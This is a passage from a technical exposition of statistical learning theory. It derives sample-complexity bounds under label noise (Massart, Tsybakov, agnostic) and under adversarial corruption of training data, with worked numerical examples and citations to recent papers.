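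The saving over the agnostic setting also depends on having a single source of data. Suppose 20 hospitals share the same correct rule but have different patients, and 25% of labels are flipped everywhere. Take d = 10 and ε = 0.01. With correct labels, learning a good rule for every hospital takes on the order of (d + 20)/ε examples in total, or 3,000. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that with noise it takes at least on the order of d/ε + 20 · min(1/ε², d/ε), or 21,000, which is no better than learning each hospital separately. The difference arises because the learner has to check which hospitals a shared rule already suits. With correct labels, a few mistakes are enough to show that a rule is bad. With noise, even the correct rule disagrees with 25% of labels, so for each hospital the learner must either distinguish an error rate of 0.25 from one of 0.26, which takes about 1/ε² examples,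 or learn the rule from scratch, which takes about d/ε.

### Sample size and running time

None of these bounds limits the learner's computing time. For linear rules, often called halfspaces, that limit changes what a learner can promise.

Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study inputs of length 1 that all lie at least a distance γ from the true boundary. With unlimited computation, about 1/(hγ²ε) examples are enough to reach error L\* + ε. The known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only η + ε, and earlier work gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general. For example, if labels flip with probability 0.4 on 1% of inputs and never elsewhere, η is 0.4 and L\* is 0.004. At ε = 0.01, the guaranteed error is then 0.014 with unlimited computation and 0.41 with the polynomial-time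 algorithms. Under random classification noise, L\* equals η, so the two guarantees are the same.

Even for the weaker guarantee, whether halfspaces are efficiently learnable under Massart noise was a longstanding open question until an improper polynomial-time learner appeared in 2019, according to *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025). Later work reduced the number of examples to about 1/(γ⁴ε³). The learner of Diakonikolas and Zarifis needs about 1/(γ²ε²). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is a million examples instead of ten billion, before constants and logarithms. Its dependence on ε matches what the hardness evidence allows.

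The algorithm minimises a sequence of convex losses, because minimising the number of mistakes directly is intractable. One convenient convex loss takes 1 if the rule is wrong on an example and 0 otherwise, subtracts η, and multiplies the result by the example's distance from the boundary. The multiplier makes the loss convex but gives distant examples too much influence, so at each step the algorithm divides by the distance from the current boundary, with a floor to avoid dividing by nearly zero. The loss then behaves almost like a count of mistakes. Subtracting η explains the form of the guarantee, because the algorithm uses only the bound η(x) ≤ η and so cannot detect when a lower error is achievable.

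Under stronger assumptions about the inputs, a learner can again achieve L\* + ε. In the table, the cap η is a fixed number below one half, and k is the number of measurements.

| Inputs and boundary | Error guaranteed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at least γ from the boundary, unlimited time | L\* + ε | about 1/(hγ²ε) examples |
| Distance at least γ from the boundary, polynomial time | η + ε | about 1/(γ²ε²) examples |
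| Gaussian inputs, boundary through the origin | L\* + ε | time polynomial in k and 1/ε |
| Gaussian inputs, any boundary | L\* + ε | time about k raised to a multiple of log(1/ε) |

The algorithm in the last row takes more than polynomial time. A matching lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages and include most known methods.

### When the cap fails, and how to notice

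Annotators may split evenly on a blurry image or an ambiguous sentence, and then the noise rate has no cap below one half. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, point out that even the standard logistic regression model breaks the assumption if inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary, because the two labels become equally likely there. Suppose 2% of inputs have coin-toss labels. A rule's predictions on them don't affect its excess error, but they can raise its clean error by 2 percentage points, and no number of labels will reveal this. On inputs with η(x) = 0.49, predictions do affect the excess error, but learning which label is more likely takes very many examples.

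Tsybakov noise is a weaker assumption that permits such inputs if they are rare. It requires the probability that η(x) lies within t of one half to be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. Hanneke and colleagues proved in August 2026 that the optimal sample size is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε^(2−α), without an extra logarithmic factor, which closed a twenty-year-old gap. Their learner is proper. It separates the inputs into regions of increasing noise, keeps the rules that do nearly as well as ERM in each region, and outputs any rule kept in all of them. For α = 1/2, the running example needs on the order of 13,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Those constants grow without limit as α approaches 1, and even at α = 1/2 the proof requires n to be at least of order 12²⁴(d + ln(1/δ)), so the theorem establishes the rate but doesn't give a usable sample size.

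We can check a claimed cap η using only the training error. If the assumption holds, f is in the class and has error at most η, so with probability at least 0.95 the training error of ERM is at most η + √(ln 20/(2n)). With η = 0.4 and 5,000 examples, a training error above 0.417 is strong evidence against the assumption. A lower training error does not confirm it, since the noise may be concentrated on a few inputs and exceed η there.

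Repeated labels are more informative. Two independent annotators disagree about an input with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Under a cap of 0.1 this is at most 0.18, compared with 0.5 for coin tosses. About twenty double-labelled images from a suspect group are enough to distinguish the two. Under a cap of 0.4 the limit is 0.48, and the same test needs nearly 7,000 images. The group should be chosen by its inputs, for example all blurry images, before anyone looks at the labels. This test cannot detect shared mistakes. If most annotators miss the same kind of tumour, they agree even though η(x) exceeds one half, and only a better reference, such as a biopsy, will reveal the error.

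Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, gave the first efficient formal test of the noise assumption for halfspaces. It covers Gaussian inputs, boundaries through the origin and a fixed cap on the noise rate below one half. The algorithm either rejects the data or outputs a rule with a certificate that its error is at most L\* + ε. When the assumptions hold, it must accept with high probability. The certificate is valid even when they fail, so acceptance confirms that the rule is good but not that the noise model holds. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, extended this to boundaries that need not pass through the origin. The running time is k raised to a power of order 1/h² times a power of log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. The factor 1/h² is 25 at h = 0.2, and they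 give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid it.

Goel and colleagues show that, under standard hardness assumptions, certification takes more than polynomial time if the cap on the noise rate can reach one half. The tester would have to accept labels that are pure coin tosses, because every rule is optimal for them. But no known efficient method can distinguish these labels from those of certain other data sets, which some halfspace predicts better than chance.

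## How many examples are needed when nothing is assumed about the labels

In the agnostic setting, the sample complexity is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². For the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), this is 130,000 examples before constants, compared with 1,300 for correct labels. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples here, but only doubles it when the labels are correct or the noise is well below its cap. ERM attains this order for every class.

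David Haussler, and later Michael Kearns and colleagues, introduced the agnostic model in the early 1990s. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), it is called agnostic because designers of a learner "may have no prior knowledge about the target function". *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) credits the lower bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and the matching upper bound to Michel Talagrand in 1994. The model still assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which we measure the error.

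### Biased coins on a shattered set, without a cap

Take d points that the class shatters, each with probability 1/d, and choose a small margin γ. For each point, flip a fair coin once to decide whether its probability of being labeled 1 is (1 + γ)/2 or (1 − γ)/2. Each time the point is sampled, its label is drawn independently with that probability.

The best rule predicts the likelier label everywhere. It belongs to the class because the class produces every labelling of these points, and its error is L\* = (1 − γ)/2. A wrong prediction at one point costs γ/d, so

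excess error = γ × (fraction of the points predicted wrongly).

The construction is the same as for Massart noise, except that the adversary can now make γ arbitrarily small. A smaller γ makes the two biases harder to tell apart, but each mistake then adds less excess error, so the worst γ for the learner depends on n.

Consider one point with k recorded labels. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities of a given record under the two biases. Any procedure that guesses the bias from the record has one error probability for each bias. Their sum is at least 1 − V, where V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same set of records. To bound V, define the overlap as the sum of √(P₊P₋) over all possible records. For a single toss it is

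2 · √((1 + γ)/2 · (1 − γ)/2) = √(1 − γ²).

Overlaps of independent tosses multiply, so the overlap for k tosses is (1 − γ²)^(k/2). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives V² ≤ 1 − overlap², and therefore

V ≤ √(1 − (1 − γ²)ᵏ) ≤ γ√k.

Every procedure is wrong with probability at least (1 − γ√k)/2, averaged over the two biases. When k is well below 1/γ², this bound is close to 1/2, so no procedure does much better than a blind guess.

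The labels at other points reveal nothing about this one, because separate coins settled the biases. A point receives n/d examples on average, and the average of √k is at most √(n/d), since the square root is concave. Averaged over all 2ᵈ patterns of biases, the expected excess error of any learner is therefore at least

(γ/2) · (1 − γ√(n/d)).

This lower bound is largest at γ = ½√(d/n), where it equals ⅛√(d/n). This choice requires n ≥ d/4, because γ can be at most 1. For at least one pattern, the expected excess error is at least as large as the average, so reducing it to ε for every pattern takes at least d/(64ε²) examples.

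Here, the lower bound on the expected excess error also gives a lower bound on how often a learner fails, because the excess error never exceeds γ. A learner whose excess error exceeds ε with probability at most δ therefore has an expected excess error of at most ε + δγ. With the same γ as before, some pattern forces an expected excess error of at least γ/4. For δ ≤ 1/8 this gives γ/4 ≤ ε + γ/8, so γ ≤ 8ε and n ≥ d/(256ε²). The proof requires only that the class shatters a set of d points, and it applies to improper and randomised learners.

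### One coin and the failure probability

The ln(1/δ)/ε² term can be derived using a single point that some rules in the class label 0 and others label 1. If all the probability is on that point and γ is just above ε, a wrong prediction misses the error target. The learner must therefore identify the likelier label with at most a δ chance of error, whichever label it is.

From V² ≤ 1 − overlap² it also follows that 1 − V is at least half the square of the overlap. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least (1 − γ²)ⁿ/2. Both can be at most δ only if (1 − γ²)ⁿ ≤ 4δ, which for small ε means

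n ≥ ln(1/(4δ))/ε², approximately.

A learner has to meet this requirement as well as the one from the d coins. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the sample complexity is at least of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². (An adversary who alters training labels can make the two coins look identical, and then further tosses do not help.)

Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, uses the same two constructions to study how many examples are needed when the learner must also be replicable. Two runs on separate samples, with the same random seed, must agree at each fixed input with probability at least 1 − ρ. For finite and countable domains, the sample complexity is then of order d/(ρ²ε²) + ln(1/δ)/ε². With ρ = 0.05, the term that depends on d is 400 times as large as it is without this requirement.

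### The running example

The factor ⅛ comes from inequalities that each loosen the bound. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, computed the worst case exactly. For the class of all labellings of d points, a form of ERM achieves the lowest possible worst-case expected excess error. It predicts the majority label at each point, breaks a tie in favour of the label seen first there, and picks either label with equal probability at a point absent from the sample. When n/d is large, its worst-case expected excess error is close to 0.16997·√(d/n), and the worst case occurs at γ ≈ 0.7518·√(d/n).

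Setting the expected excess error to 0.01 gives n/d = 16.997² ≈ 289 tosses per point, or about 2,900 examples for d = 10. The margin is γ = 0.7518/16.997 ≈ 0.0442. As a check, among 289 tosses the likelier label leads by 289 × 0.0442 ≈ 12.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 17. The majority is wrong with probability about 0.226, so the expected excess error is 0.226 × 0.0442 ≈ 0.0100.

For a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05) at d = 10, the confidence lower bound from the single coin is larger than the dimension lower bound from ten coins. With a single coin and γ just above 0.01, the majority of n tosses is wrong with probability 0.05 when 0.01·√n = 1.645, so about 27,000 examples are too few for any learner. With ten coins and γ just above 0.025, so that four wrong points are enough to miss the target, the bound shows only that 16,000 examples are too few.

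| Assumption about the labels | Expected excess error still about 0.01 after | The same for a target of 0.005 | Too few for excess error 0.01 with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 165 | 330 | 400 |
| Flipped with probability at most 0.4 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| None | 2,900 | 11,600 | 27,000 |

The figure of 2,900 comes from a case where the labels are almost pure noise. The best rule in the class has an error of 0.478, and a learner that exactly meets the target has an error of 0.488, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A given model's data may or may not resemble this case.

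Published constants need checking too. Kontorovich and Pinelis found an error in a textbook proof whose stated bound is equivalent to 8d/ε² examples, or 800,000 in the running example. The argument supports only d/(512ε²), or about 195.

### Why ERM is enough

For a finite class of M rules, the comparison used for Massart noise still works, with Hoeffding's inequality in place of the Chernoff bound. The probability that a rule with excess error above ε makes no more mistakes on the sample than the best rule is at most e^(−nε²/2). ERM therefore meets the target once n ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(M/δ). For the class of all 1,024 labellings of ten points, this is about 198,500 examples, which confirms that the textbook figure of 800,000 cannot be right.

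For infinite classes, a measure of how well the class fits noise replaces ln M. Write the labels as +1 and −1, attach a random sign to each of n points, and find the rule whose predictions agree best with the signs, in the sense that the sum of sign × prediction is largest. The average of this largest sum over all choices of signs is the Rademacher width, R. A version of the second-sample argument shows that the expected excess error of ERM is at most R/n, averaged over samples. The excess error stays within a further √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. By Sauer's lemma R is at most √(2nd·ln(en/d)), so with probability at least 1 − δ

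excess error of ERM ≤ √(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/n).

In the running example, the right-hand side falls to 0.01 at about 3.64 million examples. That number holds for every class with d = 10 and every distribution.

The factor ln(en/d) is an artefact of treating all labelling patterns as unrelated. Talagrand's bound avoids it by chaining, which approximates each rule in steps. At resolution r, the class has only about (1/r)ᵈ patterns that differ on more than a fraction r of the points. Moving to the next resolution changes only about a fraction r of the predictions, so the change in training error fluctuates by only about √(r/n). Each step contributes about √(r·d·ln(1/r)/n) to the bound, and the sum over r = 1, ½, ¼ and so on is a constant times √(d/n). The version that Mathiasen and colleagues use gives R ≤ 60√(dn). With this constant, the running example needs about 360 million examples,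 so the bound with the logarithm is the better one to quote.

ERM can still be hard to compute. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that computing the Rademacher width for a given sample is NP-hard for some classes. The width is an average over random choices of signs, and finding the maximum for each choice is an ERM problem with random labels.

### Close to the best rule, or close to correct

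The agnostic guarantee limits a rule's error relative to L\*, whereas an absolute guarantee limits the error itself. A rule that is wrong for 31% of patients therefore meets the agnostic target if L\* is 30%.

The training error shows whether L\* is the problem. ERM never makes more mistakes on the sample than the best rule in the class, and the training error of that fixed rule is close to L\*. If ERM has a training error of 0.30 on 15,000 examples, then with 95% confidence L\* is at least 0.29. More data will not bring the error of any rule in this class below that. A richer class might contain a rule with lower error, but its d would be larger.

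The easiest way to get an absolute guarantee is to test the chosen rule on labelled examples that played no part in choosing it. With 15,000 such examples, the true error exceeds the observed error by at most 0.01 with probability at least 95%. This guarantee does not depend on the VC dimension, because only one rule is tested. It applies to the rule that the learner has already produced, whereas the sample-size bounds guarantee in advance how close the learner's error will come to L\*.

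Some theorems guarantee an error close to a multiple of L\* rather than close to L\* itself. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) gives a computationally efficient combination of ERM rules whose error is at most 2.1·L\* plus terms of the optimal order. The multiplier adds about 0.001 when L\* = 0.001, which is within the target, but it adds 0.088 when L\* = 0.08, which is almost nine times the target.

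### When the best rule is nearly right

If L\* is small, the adversary can make fewer of the labels random. For example, if L\* = 0.08, it can spread about a fifth of the probability over nine points with random labels and give the tenth point a fixed label. Mistakes on the nine points then count for a fifth as much, and only a fifth of the examples give any information about them. The expected excess error reaches 0.01 after about 500 examples instead of 2,900.

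The general lower bound on the excess error, which also gave the earlier estimates for data with label errors, is of order

√(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

which corresponds to (d + ln(1/δ))·(L\*/ε² + 1/ε) examples.

ERM does not quite keep up. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give its excess error as at most of order

√(L\*(d·ln(1/L\*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

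When L\* is near one half, the factor ln(1/L\*) is about 0.7 and does not weaken the guarantee, which is why ERM is optimal in the worst case. At L\* = 0.001, the factor is 6.9. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no proper learner can avoid this factor in general, as long as L\* is below some constant and not too small relative to d·ln(n/d)/n.

The construction uses the class of functions equal to 1 at exactly d points. Suppose there are 100 points, d = 10, and every label is 0. A rule then errs exactly at the ten points where it predicts 1. Ten of the points have probability 0.008 each, and the other ninety have probability about 0.0102 each. The best rule in the class predicts 1 on the ten rarer points and has error L\* = 0.08. A proper learner, which must choose a rule from the class, has to guess which points are rarer from how often each has appeared. By a rough calculation, the ten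 points seen least often in 6,000 examples still include between four and five wrong ones on average. Each adds about 0.0022 to the error, so the excess error is about 0.01. An improper learner, which can choose a rule outside the class, can predict 0 everywhere and make no errors.

Hanneke and colleagues also built the first learner that provably beats ERM in this setting. It searches for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so a large share of their mistakes lies there. Suppose two rules each err on 8% of inputs and disagree on 4%. Their errors add up to 16%, and the disagreements account for 4% of inputs, which leaves 12%, so both rules are wrong on 6% of inputs. On the 96% of inputs where they agree, the error is only 6.25%. The learner repeats this on the part where the rules agree, until the remaining error is small or all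 good rules there are nearly alike. It then runs ERM separately on the inputs where some pair disagreed and on the rest. The resulting bound has the right square-root term but an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the term that matters when L\* is close to zero.

### The optimal learner of August 2026

Mathiasen and colleagues removed the last factor with a learner that matches the lower bound up to a constant for every L\*. The learner extends the one-inclusion graph to labels that no rule in the class fits.

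1. Take n points with some labelling v, and let ρ(v) be the number of mistakes that the best rule makes on it. Hide the label at one point p, pick a random half of the other points, and fit a rule to those. Let w(v, p) be the probability, over the choice of half, that the fitted rule is wrong at p. If v and v′ differ only at p, the fitted rule is the same for both, so it is wrong for exactly one of them. Hence w(v, p) + w(v′, p) = 1.

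2. The best rule makes about ρ(v)/2 of its mistakes on a random half, and the fitted rule makes no more than that there. On the other half it can do worse only to the extent that the class can fit the random split, which is what the Rademacher width measures. Adding up w(v, p) over any set of m points therefore gives at most ρ(v) + 60√(dm).

3. With m = n, this is only the ordinary agnostic rate. To improve it, the learner replaces the random fits with fixed predictions. These come from the directions of the edges, as in the original one-inclusion graph, but the graph now contains all 2ⁿ labellings. The edges leaving v are again the mistakes on v. By Hall's theorem, directions exist that keep every labelling within a given budget of mistakes, provided that no set of labellings contains more edges than its budgets add up to. For an edge to lie inside such a set, flipping the label must lead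 to another member of the set. Mathiasen and colleagues show that, in a suitable average, the number m of points where this happens is at most of order ρ(v) + d. The number of mistakes on v is then at most ρ(v) + 120√(dρ(v)) + 7,202d.

4. That result limits only the average number of mistakes over hidden points. To get a guarantee for most samples, the learner again trains on prefixes of the data, here from about a third of the sample to two thirds, and averages the predictions into a score between −1 and 1.

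5. A majority vote would turn the score into a label but could double the error. Doubling is harmless when L\* = 0, but it would turn 0.08 into 0.16. The learner instead uses the last third of the data to choose a cut-off for the score. At least one cut-off does as well as predicting at random in proportion to the score, and choosing among cut-offs adds an error that does not depend on d.

The coefficient of 1 on ρ(v) in step 3 is essential. Long's earlier orientation of the same graph had a coefficient of 15, which gives a bound above 1 when L\* = 0.08.

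The theorem determines the order of the sample complexity, but its constant is 2 × 10⁸ in the sharper of its two forms. At L\* = 0.08 the running example would need about 5 × 10²⁰ examples. The construction also chooses directions on a graph of 2ⁿ labellings, so it cannot be run on a large sample. ERM, with its 3.64 million examples, remains the practical reference.

### Fixed labels and partly defined rules

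The coin argument relies on a point's label changing from one appearance to the next. If each input has a fixed label, a learner can memorise it after one look. Ben-David and colleagues showed in November 2026 how far this helps. The answer depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. For finite K, the sample complexity is at most of order

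(K^(1/3)·d^(2/3) + K^(1/3)·min(ln(1/δ), K)^(2/3) + ln(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes this is also necessary. Functions equal to 1 at exactly ten integers have K = 20, so the running example needs roughly 2,000 examples before constants and logarithms.

Thresholds on a continuous measurement have infinite diameter, and for them the number of examples needed is again on the order of 1/ε². The adversary can fix each input's label in advance with one toss of a biased coin, and spread the probability over so many inputs that the learner almost never sees one twice. The learner then can't distinguish these fixed labels from labels tossed afresh for each example, and memorising them doesn't help it predict the labels of new inputs.

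ERM can fail when rules are undefined at some inputs. Classes of such rules, called partial classes, can express a margin, for example by leaving a linear rule undefined close to its boundary. An undefined prediction counts as a mistake. One partial class contains the rule that predicts 1 everywhere and all rules that predict 1 on some finite set and are undefined elsewhere. No rule in this class predicts 0, so its VC dimension is 0. If every label is 1, ERM may still choose the rule defined only on the sample. That rule has no training errors, but its true error is 1 if the input is a continuous measurement.

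In November 2026 Zou proved that partial classes nevertheless need no more examples than ordinary ones, up to a constant factor. A deterministic learner succeeds with on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, whereas the best earlier bound had an extra factor of ln²(d/ε) on d. Zou counts an undefined prediction as disagreeing with the random sign, whichever sign it is, and shows that the Rademacher width defined this way is still at most a constant times √(dn). This bound yields a good prediction for each hidden label, even though training errors remain unreliable for some rules, as the example above shows. The averaging and cut-off steps of Mathiasen and colleagues then turn those predictions into a single rule defined everywhere.

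## When an adversary alters the training examples

The guarantees so far assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which we measure the error. If an adversary can alter some of the examples, part of the error may remain no matter how many examples the learner has. The size of this irreducible error depends on the corruption budget α, the fraction of the sample that the adversary may change. With α = 0.01, an adversary who tries to raise the overall error can force an error of 1% or 2%, whatever the VC dimension d. An adversary who knows which test example the learner will face can force an error of order dα, which is 1% for d = 1 and 10% for d = 10.

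| Adversary | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | the distribution, the true rule and the learner's current state | replace the examples that chance puts under its control, each with probability α |
| Nasty | the same, and the whole sample | choose about αn examples and replace them |
| Targeted | the whole sample and the test example | choose up to αn examples and replace them |
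| Monotone | the true rule, the distribution and the whole sample | add examples with correct labels |

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after introducing the PAC model. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced the nasty adversary.

### An error floor that does not depend on d

For malicious and nasty noise, we assume that some rule f in the class labels every unaltered example correctly, and we measure error as disagreement with f.

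In the earlier example of thresholds on a blood-test reading, suppose one patient in 99 has reading 4 and the true threshold is either 3.5 or 4.5, so the two rules disagree only about these patients. A malicious adversary with α = 0.01 replaces every example it controls with a patient who has reading 4 and the wrong label. Correctly labelled patients with reading 4 then make up 0.99 × 1/99 = 1% of the sample, and wrongly labelled ones another 1%. The sample has the same distribution under either threshold, so more examples do not help. Whatever the learner predicts at reading 4, it is wrong for one of the two thresholds, with an error of 1/99.

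For general α, the same balance gives an irreducible error of α/(1 − α). Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave the equivalent condition that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if α < ε/(1 + ε). Their version uses four inputs instead of two because their learner draws positive and negative examples from separate sources. The argument above needs only two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, so a larger VC dimension does not increase the irreducible error.

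A nasty adversary can do twice as much damage. Suppose that 2% of patients have reading 4. The adversary looks through the sample and flips the labels of half of these patients, which uses a budget of 0.01. Whichever cut is correct, the labels at reading 4 now look like tosses of a fair coin, and a wrong prediction there adds 2 percentage points to the error rate. A malicious adversary could not create this even split, because it cannot choose which examples to overwrite. It would add wrong labels amounting to 1% of the sample but leave nearly all the correct ones in place.

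With a large enough sample, ERM's error rate comes arbitrarily close to both lower bounds. The true rule makes at most αn mistakes on the altered sample, so the ERM rule makes at most αn too. Under malicious noise, even if all of these fall on the (1 − α)n unaltered examples, the mistake rate there is at most α/(1 − α). Under nasty noise, the adversary changed at most αn examples, so the ERM rule would have made at most 2αn mistakes on the original sample. By the usual bounds for clean data, the ERM rule's error rate on fresh examples is then at most slightly higher than these rates when the sample is large. Running ERM does not require knowing α.

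In the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), a learner can therefore meet the target only if α is below 0.0099 for malicious noise, or below 0.005 for nasty noise.

### Where d enters the sample size

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a paper by Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors, gives a lower bound for malicious noise. Let Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − α be the distance between the actual budget and the largest one that a learner could tolerate. Any learner then needs at least on the order of

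ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. The two-cut argument accounts for the first term. If reading 4 has probability ε, its correct labels arrive at rate (1 − α)ε and its wrong ones at rate α. The difference between these rates is (1 + ε)Δ. After n examples, the correct labels lead by about nΔ on average, but the lead fluctuates by about √(εn). The majority label becomes reliable only when n is well above ε/Δ².

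For the second term, the adversary makes one input unlearnable, which uses up α/(1 − α) of the permitted error. This leaves about Δ for the other inputs, so the rare-point argument for correct labels applies with Δ in place of ε.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.005, the formula gives about 2,500 examples before constants, most of them from the term with d. With α = 0.0095, it gives about 87,000, most of them from the term without d. The constants are large. By direct calculation, even for a class with d = 1, the majority label at reading 4 is still wrong in 5% of samples of about 320,000 examples when α = 0.0095. Near the limit, ERM can need more examples than some other learners. Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors showed that it can need on the order of dε/Δ² examples, or about 620,000 for d = 10 and α = 0.0095.

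The tolerable budget itself can depend on d if the learner sees only positive examples, those whose true label is 1. Kearns and Li show that the budget is then at most about ε/d, or 0.1% of the sample in the running example. Suppose the true rule assigns the label 1 to all but one of about d points, and the learner has to find the exception. The adversary inserts the exception, labeled 1, as often as each of the other points appears, so the learner can't tell it from the rest. If the learner also saw negative examples, it could identify the exception as the point they came from.

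### Random predictions

The two-cut argument assumes that the learner commits to one label at reading 4. If it instead tosses a fair coin for each new patient with that reading, it is wrong half the time under either cut, and the error falls from 1/99 to 1/198. No learner can do better, and for more than twenty years nobody knew whether one could do this well with a reasonable number of examples. Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors had reached 6/7 of the deterministic floor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) came within ε of half that floor, using on the order of d/ε² examples.

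Blanc's learner looks for a randomised prediction h such that, for every rule c in the class, the expected number of mistakes h makes on the examples c fits is at most half the number of examples c gets wrong. The true rule gets at most αn examples wrong, so h makes at most αn/2 mistakes in expectation on the unaltered ones, even though the learner never identifies the true rule or the unaltered examples. To find h, the learner keeps a weighted mixture of rules. It uses ERM to find the rule for which the condition fails by the most, gives that rule more weight, and repeats. The final prediction favours the majority more strongly than the mixture's weights do. For example, if rules with three quarters of the weight predict 1, h predicts 1 with probability at least 5/6.

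| Adversary | Floor for fixed predictions | Floor for random predictions | Random predictions, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | α/(1 − α) | ½ · α/(1 − α) | 0.5% |
| Nasty | 2α | 3α/2 | 1.5% |
| Nasty, learner knows how inputs are distributed | 2α | α | 1% |
| Nasty, but changes labels only | 2α | α | 1% |

The error is 3α/2 because a nasty adversary can also hide part of the population. If it replaces all the examples from a region of probability α, the sample looks as if it were drawn from a distribution without that region and then corrupted by malicious noise. A learner with error τ under malicious noise still has error τ on the remaining 1 − α of the population, but may be wrong everywhere in the missing region. Its total error is at most (1 − α)τ + α, which is 3α/2 for Blanc's learner. Blanc proved that no learner can do better without knowing the input distribution. A trustworthy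 set of unlabelled examples removes this disadvantage, because the learner can compare it with the sample to detect which inputs have become too rare or too common.

In many applications, the learner can get this gain without random predictions. The lower bounds for fixed predictions use distributions that put a noticeable share of the probability on one input. If no single input is common, the learner can draw its random predictions once, keep them fixed, and have nearly the same error. The learner must still be improper, meaning that it can use rules outside the class. Blanc shows that even at d = 1, choosing at random among rules in the class cannot achieve the lower bounds for random predictions.

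Nasty noise differs from malicious noise more in its effect on running time than in its effect on error. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a polynomial-time learner tolerates malicious noise on every input distribution, another tolerates nasty noise at the same rate. This fails for a single known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any ratio r there is a class that a polynomial-time learner can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate α, but that no polynomial-time learner can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate α/r. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners whose output does not change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. Other learners can exploit such a pair, since at least one of the two examples must come from the adversary.

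### Poisoning aimed at one test case

A company might plant fake reviews to change what a recommendation system shows one user, without caring about the system's overall accuracy. In the targeted model, the training sample and a test example are drawn independently. The adversary sees both and changes up to αn training examples. The learner's error is how often it then mislabels the test example. The adversary can choose a different set of changes for each test example, which is why d now affects the irreducible error.

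Suppose first that the original labels are all correct. Take ten points that the class shatters, give nine of them a probability slightly below α each, and give the tenth the remaining probability. In a large sample, each of the nine points appears fewer than αn times. When the test case is one of them, the adversary overwrites every example of that point, and the learner has to guess its label. With α = 0.01, the nine points have a total probability of almost 0.09, so the expected error is about 0.045. An adversary who did not know the test case could erase only one of the nine points and would cause a ninth of this error.

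A majority vote limits the damage by splitting the sample into 4αn blocks of 1/(4α) examples each (25 examples at α = 0.01) and training a one-inclusion learner on every block. The adversary can spoil at most αn blocks, a quarter of them, so the vote is wrong only if at least another quarter would have been wrong without any poisoning. The expected error of a single block is at most 4dα, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 16dα. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues established in 2022 that the optimal rate is of order dα and that a deterministic learner attains it. Because of the factor of 16, the vote at α = 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 16% for d = 1 and guarantees nothing for d = 10.

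In the agnostic setting, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the optimal excess error is of order √(dα), up to a logarithmic factor. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Irreducible error at α = 0.01 | Order | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or nasty noise | α | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Targeted, original labels correct | dα | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Targeted, agnostic | √(dα) | 0.10 | 0.32 |

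### The poisoned coin

The agnostic lower bound starts with a single input whose label is 1 with probability p. The training sample consists of n independent draws of this label, and the learner has to predict one more draw. Without poisoning, the learner could work out which label is more likely from enough draws.

Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n unaltered tosses of a coin with bias p. If the test label is 1, the adversary changes some 1s to 0s, so that the sample looks like tosses with bias p − α. If the test label is 0, it shifts the bias up to p + α. For p ≥ ½, the learner's excess error is then

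p · (1 − F(p − α)) + (1 − p) · F(p + α) − (1 − p) ≥ ½ · (F(p + α) − F(p − α)),

and the same lower bound holds for p below ½. Poisoning therefore costs the learner most where F is steep. If F were flat, poisoning would achieve little, but the learner would also be ignoring its data.

With α = 0.01, compare the biases 0.4 and 0.6. There are two cases.

- If F rises by less than 0.5 between them, the learner does badly even on unaltered data. Its excess error is 0.2 · F(0.4) at bias 0.4 and 0.2 · (1 − F(0.6)) at bias 0.6, and at least one of these is above 0.05.
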